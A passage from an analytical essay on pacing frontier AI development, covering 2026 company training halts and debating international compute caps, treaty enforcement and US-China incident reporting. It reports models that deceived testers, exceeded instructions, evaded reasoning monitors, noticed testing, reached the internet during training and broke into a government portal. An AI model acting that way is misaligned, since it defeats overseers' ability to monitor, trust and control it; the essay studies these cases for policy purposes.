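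OpenAI says it followed its framework, which permits the release of a Critical model with adequate safeguards. The Critical level was therefore not a stopping point, and OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds. A developer near a threshold may learn things that justify new rules, but that is also when it has the most to gain from looser ones.

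### The halts of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI held back several training runs and cancelled a release, and Anthropic delayed one stage of training.

| Work held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
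| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety and alignment tests | Cancelled; successor released on 17 November |
| A stage of pre-training at Anthropic | Strengthening safety | Not reported |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its results. Pre-training comes first and teaches a model patterns from large amounts of data.

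OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the August halts as costly. Many Astra workloads stayed on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. New monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covered.

That monitoring includes a stopping rule. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. In November OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese site IT Home (2026). For activity that the monitors catch, the lag could therefore be about an hour, compared with at least a week in the Hugging Face attack.

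Shutting down one run quickly does not stop capability from growing across a company or address behaviour that monitors miss. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with no internet access for frontier models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

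OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case of a company giving up a product for safety. The model failed safety tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions.

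The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out less than two months later, and OpenAI's published safety results for it were mixed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He argues that OpenAI is losing ground if scores stay similar while the tests become more misleading. In the buffer calculation, m may be growing, in which case the stopping score should fall. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High level for AI self-improvement.

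### Did the rules hold?

A critic can argue that competition weakened the rules. Anthropic's pledge lasted until the company thought it might have to pause alone. OpenAI released a model two days after confirming that it had reached Critical, the highest level in the company's framework. It then released another Critical model days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

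A defender can reply that the same companies delayed valuable products when nobody forced them to. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow releases. These include safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. Anthropic credits its old policy with forcing it to do safety work that competing priorities might otherwise have crowded out.

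Both accounts are partly right, because the companies' rules made them add safeguards but did not keep them below a fixed level of capability. OpenAI's two dated training pauses add up to 25 days, about a tenth of the eight months that the worked example's buffer would require. If capability doubles every four months, even a complete stop of 25 days would leave a developer only about 13 per cent below where it would otherwise have been, and these pauses did not stop all of OpenAI's work.

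Most of the halts also came after something went wrong, rather than after a capability score reached a preset level. The clearest exception is the extra security that OpenAI required once it could not rule out the Critical level. Reacting to incidents can work while failures are small and visible, but it offers little protection against a system that behaves well until it can overcome human control. A buffer is supposed to stop development before such a system exists.

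Company leaders have acknowledged that acting alone is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Evaluators could check whether a company was keeping to its safety margin, though the pledges did not set a margin.

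Commercial motives complicate these calls. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are sincere, but that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A company in that position gains if everyone slows down. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

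By late November the question had shifted to unreleased models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said their next models were better than any released system at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in internal tests. Options under discussion included keeping future models in-house and halting the training of more advanced ones. On 22 November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company had committed to such a limit.

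A model kept inside the laboratory can still help build its successor, so withholding it would not have the same effect as halting training. Capability could keep rising towards the danger threshold while rivals, who see only what a company releases, think progress has stopped. Anthropic told Axios that withholding a model does not remove the risk.

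## Can an agreed line stand in for the unknown threshold?

A developer that stops alone gives up its lead and delays the danger only a little, so a limit on AI helps only if its rivals observe it too. Nobody knows where the danger threshold lies, so rivals can't agree to stop there, but they could agree on a salient line, a limit that stands out to all of them whether or not it marks the true threshold. States have kept such limits in war for decades. The closest equivalent for AI is a cap on the computing power used in training, but it would need frequent revision. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to talk and to warn each other of incidents.

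### Why arbitrary limits can hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people to imagine meeting a stranger in New York when neither could tell the other where or when. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. The station was no better than many other places, but each person expected the other to think of it.

Schelling saw the same reasoning in wars that stayed limited. Enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on "no gas", because both know what it means. "Some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom, which they could not answer without talking.

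Schelling later applied the argument to nuclear weapons. The smallest do no more damage than a heavy conventional bombing raid, and in 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on military targets like any other munition. Schelling thought the difference lay in what people expected, because once a state had used one small nuclear weapon, there would be no obvious place to stop. No state has used one in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains part of this, but the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons.

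In the illustrative model of two states that don't know where the threshold lies, an agreed line could have a similar effect. With g = 0.5 and w = 1, the states can settle at any common step from 0.25 upwards, depending on what each expects of the other. A line at 0.25 would give them the same expectation, and neither would gain by crossing it. A line at 0.1 would cut the chance of disaster from 25 to 10 per cent and raise each state's expected payoff from 0.84 to 0.945. But a state that secretly went on to 0.2 would have an expected payoff of 0.96, so this line would need some enforcement. Since the gain from cheating is under 2 per cent, a modest penalty would be enough if the rival could detect the breach.

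### Four tests for a line

A line can replace an unknown threshold if it meets four conditions:

- Governments can see the line before they cross it, so nobody crosses it by mistake.
- It is hard to cross by degrees, which protects it against salami tactics.
- Rivals can check whether a state has crossed it.
- It lies below the lowest serious estimate of the threshold. If it didn't, the most cautious state would still have a reason to sabotage its rival's projects.

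Nuclear non-use passes all four tests, but none of the leading proposals for AI does.

| Proposed line | Visible in advance | Hard to cross by degrees | Checkable | Below the lowest serious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Yes | Partly | Yes, for large training runs | Depends on the number |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Partly | No | Only from inside the company | No margin |
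| No self-copying without permission | Partly | Mostly | Often only afterwards | Unclear |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | No | No | No | No |

### Capping the computing power used in training

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 order by President Joe Biden, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. Danger isn't known to begin at either number, but a power of ten is easy to agree on because it stands out, much as Grand Central Station does to people trying to meet in New York without having arranged a place.

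The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main limits:

- No training run may exceed 10²⁴ operations, and no later round of training on an existing model may exceed 10²³.
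- Developers must declare runs above 10²² and accept monitoring.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must sit in a registered facility that inspectors can monitor.
- Members must stop research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The chip limit supports the training cap. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running continuously would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer could break the cap faster only by combining more chips, which inspectors would watch for. The draft also provides for penalties and, as a last resort, allows members to act directly against a dangerous project. It would therefore keep deterrence by sabotage but make clearer what would trigger it.

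The proposed cap is low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the cap. The draft would still let people use many existing systems. A cap this low is credible to someone who fears that automated research is close, but the leading companies and governments would have to give up the most.

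Better algorithms would weaken the cap. If the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by two-thirds each year, a run at 10²⁴ operations would achieve after three years what 2.7 × 10²⁵ achieves now, which is more than GPT-4 used. Keeping the limit equally strict would mean cutting it by two-thirds every year. MIRI's draft allows its technical body to revise the numbers, and its research ban is meant to slow algorithmic progress. But a few people with a small number of chips can do that research, so inspectors would find the ban much harder to check than the cap. MIRI thinks the agreement would be sufficient if states adopted it now, but admits that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

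A cap on training also doesn't limit what people do with a finished model. A developer can run more copies without further training, and many agents working together can do harm, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. Registering chips would help, since running many copies takes many chips.

Other drafts combine several lines. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a global compute cap, with emergency response plans and an international agency to enforce it. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and colleagues, adds bans on AI systems that improve other AI systems and on systems able to break out of their environment. These bans cover more ways of losing control, but they are harder to check than the cap.

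### Lines around what AI does

"No AI doing AI research" would be as clear a line as "no gas", but the leading companies have already crossed it. The remaining option is to limit how much of the research AI may do, which raises the same questions as "some gas" and invites salami tactics. Rivals could not see that share rise from outside, since the work requires no new building or visible test. And if automated research is the danger threshold, as many researchers suspect, a ban on only full automation leaves no safety margin.

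A rule that no AI system may copy itself without human permission draws a clearer line, because people either approved a copy or they did not. But a government can't promise compliance the way it can promise not to fire a missile, because the AI system would be the one to break the rule, perhaps without its developer's knowledge. The government can promise only precautions, such as isolating systems under test, and these can be more or less effective.

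The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence would lift the ban only with scientific agreement and strong public support. It has backing in both countries. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues for putting safety first. The call is easy to understand as a political goal, but it probably sets the line too high. If control failed once AI automated its own research, the world would pass the danger threshold before anyone built a superintelligence. Developers might also recognise a superintelligence only after building it.

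### The 2°C target

Climate policy shows that governments can agree on a clear line and still be on course to cross it. They recognised the 2°C target at Copenhagen in 2009, and in Paris in 2015 they promised to keep warming well below that level. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if every country met its latest pledge, and by 2.8°C under existing policies.

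The warming target is memorable, but whether the world exceeds it depends on the combined emissions of many countries, and the target does not set each country's share of the cuts. The warming also arrives long after the emissions that cause it. So a government can sincerely support the target and still pledge too little without breaking any rule.

If the risk to everyone depends on the most capable system, an agreed line is easier to apply to AI than to climate change. A cap on each training run would apply directly to every state, so states would not have to divide up a safe total, and any state that exceeded it would clearly be in breach. An agreement to "keep AI under human control" would lack this advantage because, like the 2°C target, it describes an outcome everyone wants without specifying what anyone has to stop doing.

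### How the Montreal Protocol enforced itself

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The parties first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, then agreed to phase them out completely. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and the parties have eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls.

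Members of the Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and provided for restrictions on products that contained them. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argues that this threat turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out but loses 0.2 for every member it can no longer trade with. With ten members, it gains 1 by staying out, and with 20 it loses 1. Once membership passes 15, joining is the better choice even for a government that cares nothing about ozone. To start with enough members, the treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. From 1990, a fund also helped poorer countries pay for the change.

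Advanced chips could play the same role for AI, because few companies can make them. Treaty members could supply one another and refuse everyone else. American export controls already withhold chips from China, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on renting computing power abroad. But these controls don't offer China access in return for limiting its AI. China is in the position of a country unable to join the Montreal Protocol, which would have had no reason to comply with it.

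The leverage may also be shrinking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it was building its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Beijing can retaliate too. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in November.

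The comparison is weaker still because chemical companies found affordable substitutes for CFCs, and a country that gave them up lost no power over its rivals. A state that stopped below an AI line would give up something it believed could decide its security, so trade restrictions would have to hurt far more to have the same effect.

### Liu Chong's case against a fixed line

Liu Chong directs research on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Days after the September summit, he argued that no clear line can separate safe from dangerous AI while the technology changes so quickly. He wants China and the United States to agree on a scale of risks and adjust their responses as the risks change, instead of drawing abstract red lines. *중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), from the South Korean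 agency Newspim, relays his proposal from the South China Morning Post.

Liu would begin with a shared vocabulary that officials, companies and researchers understand. The two sides would need to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. They would not have to share their models or adopt the same industrial policy. Liu wants to separate risk management from technological competition so that risk management survives even if the competition gets worse.

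A scale suits a threshold that moves with the strength of safeguards, because it could treat careful and careless developers differently. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) includes a similar proposal, in which a joint committee of officials and outside experts would keep updating a list of tests for dangerous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to people.

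A scale that both sides can keep revising is also easier to manipulate. Each government would have a reason to place its own models a level lower and its rival's a level higher, and no plain fact would settle the argument. Canada could order a revision to its northern cod limit because one government controlled the fishery, but two rivals would have to agree on every revision, when the leader had most to lose from it.

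The two approaches are more similar than they look. Deciding when to stop training means drawing a line, so Liu's scale would contain several lines. His objection is to a line that never moves. A compute cap that fell each year on a set schedule would meet much of that objection and still give inspectors a definite number to check.

Liu's proposal also favours China in places. He notes that the most advanced American models are mostly closed to outsiders and wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks. Beijing would then learn more about models ahead of its own than Washington would learn in return. Liu does not speak for everyone at his institute. In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan (2026), who heads the institute's work on technology and cybersecurity, does want the two countries to draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. She describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which calls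 to slow down grow louder while everyone speeds up.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2023, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold AI talks, and they met in Geneva in May 2024. More than two years then passed without another official round. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. Officials resumed discussions in September 2026 alongside trade negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

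After the Washington summit that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that he understood the channel was already running (*中美AI "拐点"？*, 2026). Some people compare it to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the superpowers set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline carried encrypted telegraph messages and did not limit weapons.

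The Chinese side wanted the November round to settle the missing details. A person involved in the negotiations, cited in UDN's *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (2026), listed them as how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them and what information to include. The same person said cooperation could not begin if the two sides defined a major risk differently, which is close to Liu's position.

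Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers for a notification. The Hugging Face attack would have met some and probably not others.

| Proposed by | Trigger | Would the Hugging Face attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo, technology consultant | An AI agent gains unauthorised access to online systems in either country | Yes |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital | Probably not |
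| Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | Unexpected behaviour during AI research, or a deliberate attack using AI | Yes |
| Chinese negotiating source | A model escapes or people lose control of it | Probably |

Triolo pointed out that both governments would have to require their own companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Sisson thought that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

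All these triggers are events, and none would require a government to report that a company had trained a much more capable model that had so far behaved well. The channel can therefore help contain an accident, but a rival can't learn from it that a state is approaching a line.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour nine days later. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged closer coordination on AI safety. The Straits Times reported promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough. VOA reports that no written statement included the understanding that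 people should take part in major military decisions. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations on AI, though at the same summit he had spoken against controlling the technology.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue promised for November. A photo caption published on 24 November with Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the round as set for that month. Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. None of these accounts mentions an agreed definition of a reportable incident or any limit on capability. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

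Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow. China is behind in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to freeze the race. An agreed cap at today's level would preserve the American lead, while a higher one would let China close the gap but increase the danger.

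### How fast rivals must notice a breach

Even a well-placed line fails if a state can cross it unnoticed for long enough. Suppose a state that secretly crosses the line gains 1 unit a month until its rival notices, then loses 6 units because the rival starts racing too. Crossing is worthwhile if it stays hidden for more than six months on average.

| Chance of discovery each month | Average time hidden | Cheat's net gain | Growth in that time if capability doubles every four months |
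|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months | −4 | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 4 months | −2 | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 months | +4 | 5.7 times |
| 5% | 20 months | +14 | 32 times |

At a 25 per cent chance of discovery, cheating isn't worthwhile, but a state that cheated anyway would typically double its capability before anyone noticed. The line would therefore have to be no more than half the lowest serious estimate of the threshold, and lower still to allow time for a response. Slow detection makes cheating more tempting and each breach more dangerous. It also gives an otherwise honest government a reason to break the line first if it expects to learn of a rival's breach too late.

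The Montreal Protocol survived a violation that took years to detect. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Some producers had broken the rules for about five years, but the delay did limited harm because the ozone layer changes slowly. A similar delay could matter more under an AI agreement, since capability that doubled every four months would double 15 times in five years.

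How quickly a crossing would be detected depends on the line. The world would know within minutes that a state had used a nuclear weapon. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for weeks or months, so inspectors in data centres could notice it while it was under way. People outside a company might never notice AI taking over its research. Even companies can be slow to learn what their own systems have done. CCTV reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and that the company apologised publicly on 28 September. In such cases, governments cannot warn each other until the developer knows there is a problem.

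Too many false alarms can also destroy an agreed line. If monitoring wrongly indicates a breach in 5 per cent of months, there is a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If each alarm sent the rival back to racing, nearly half of the agreements that both sides were keeping would collapse within 12 months. The incident channel could help even without a reporting duty, because a government could ask about a suspicious data centre before responding to it. Such a pause can prevent a mistaken response, as in a CNN report cited by CCTV. American forces nearly boarded a merchant ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo as nuclear material, and stopped only because an officer checked how analysts had produced the report.
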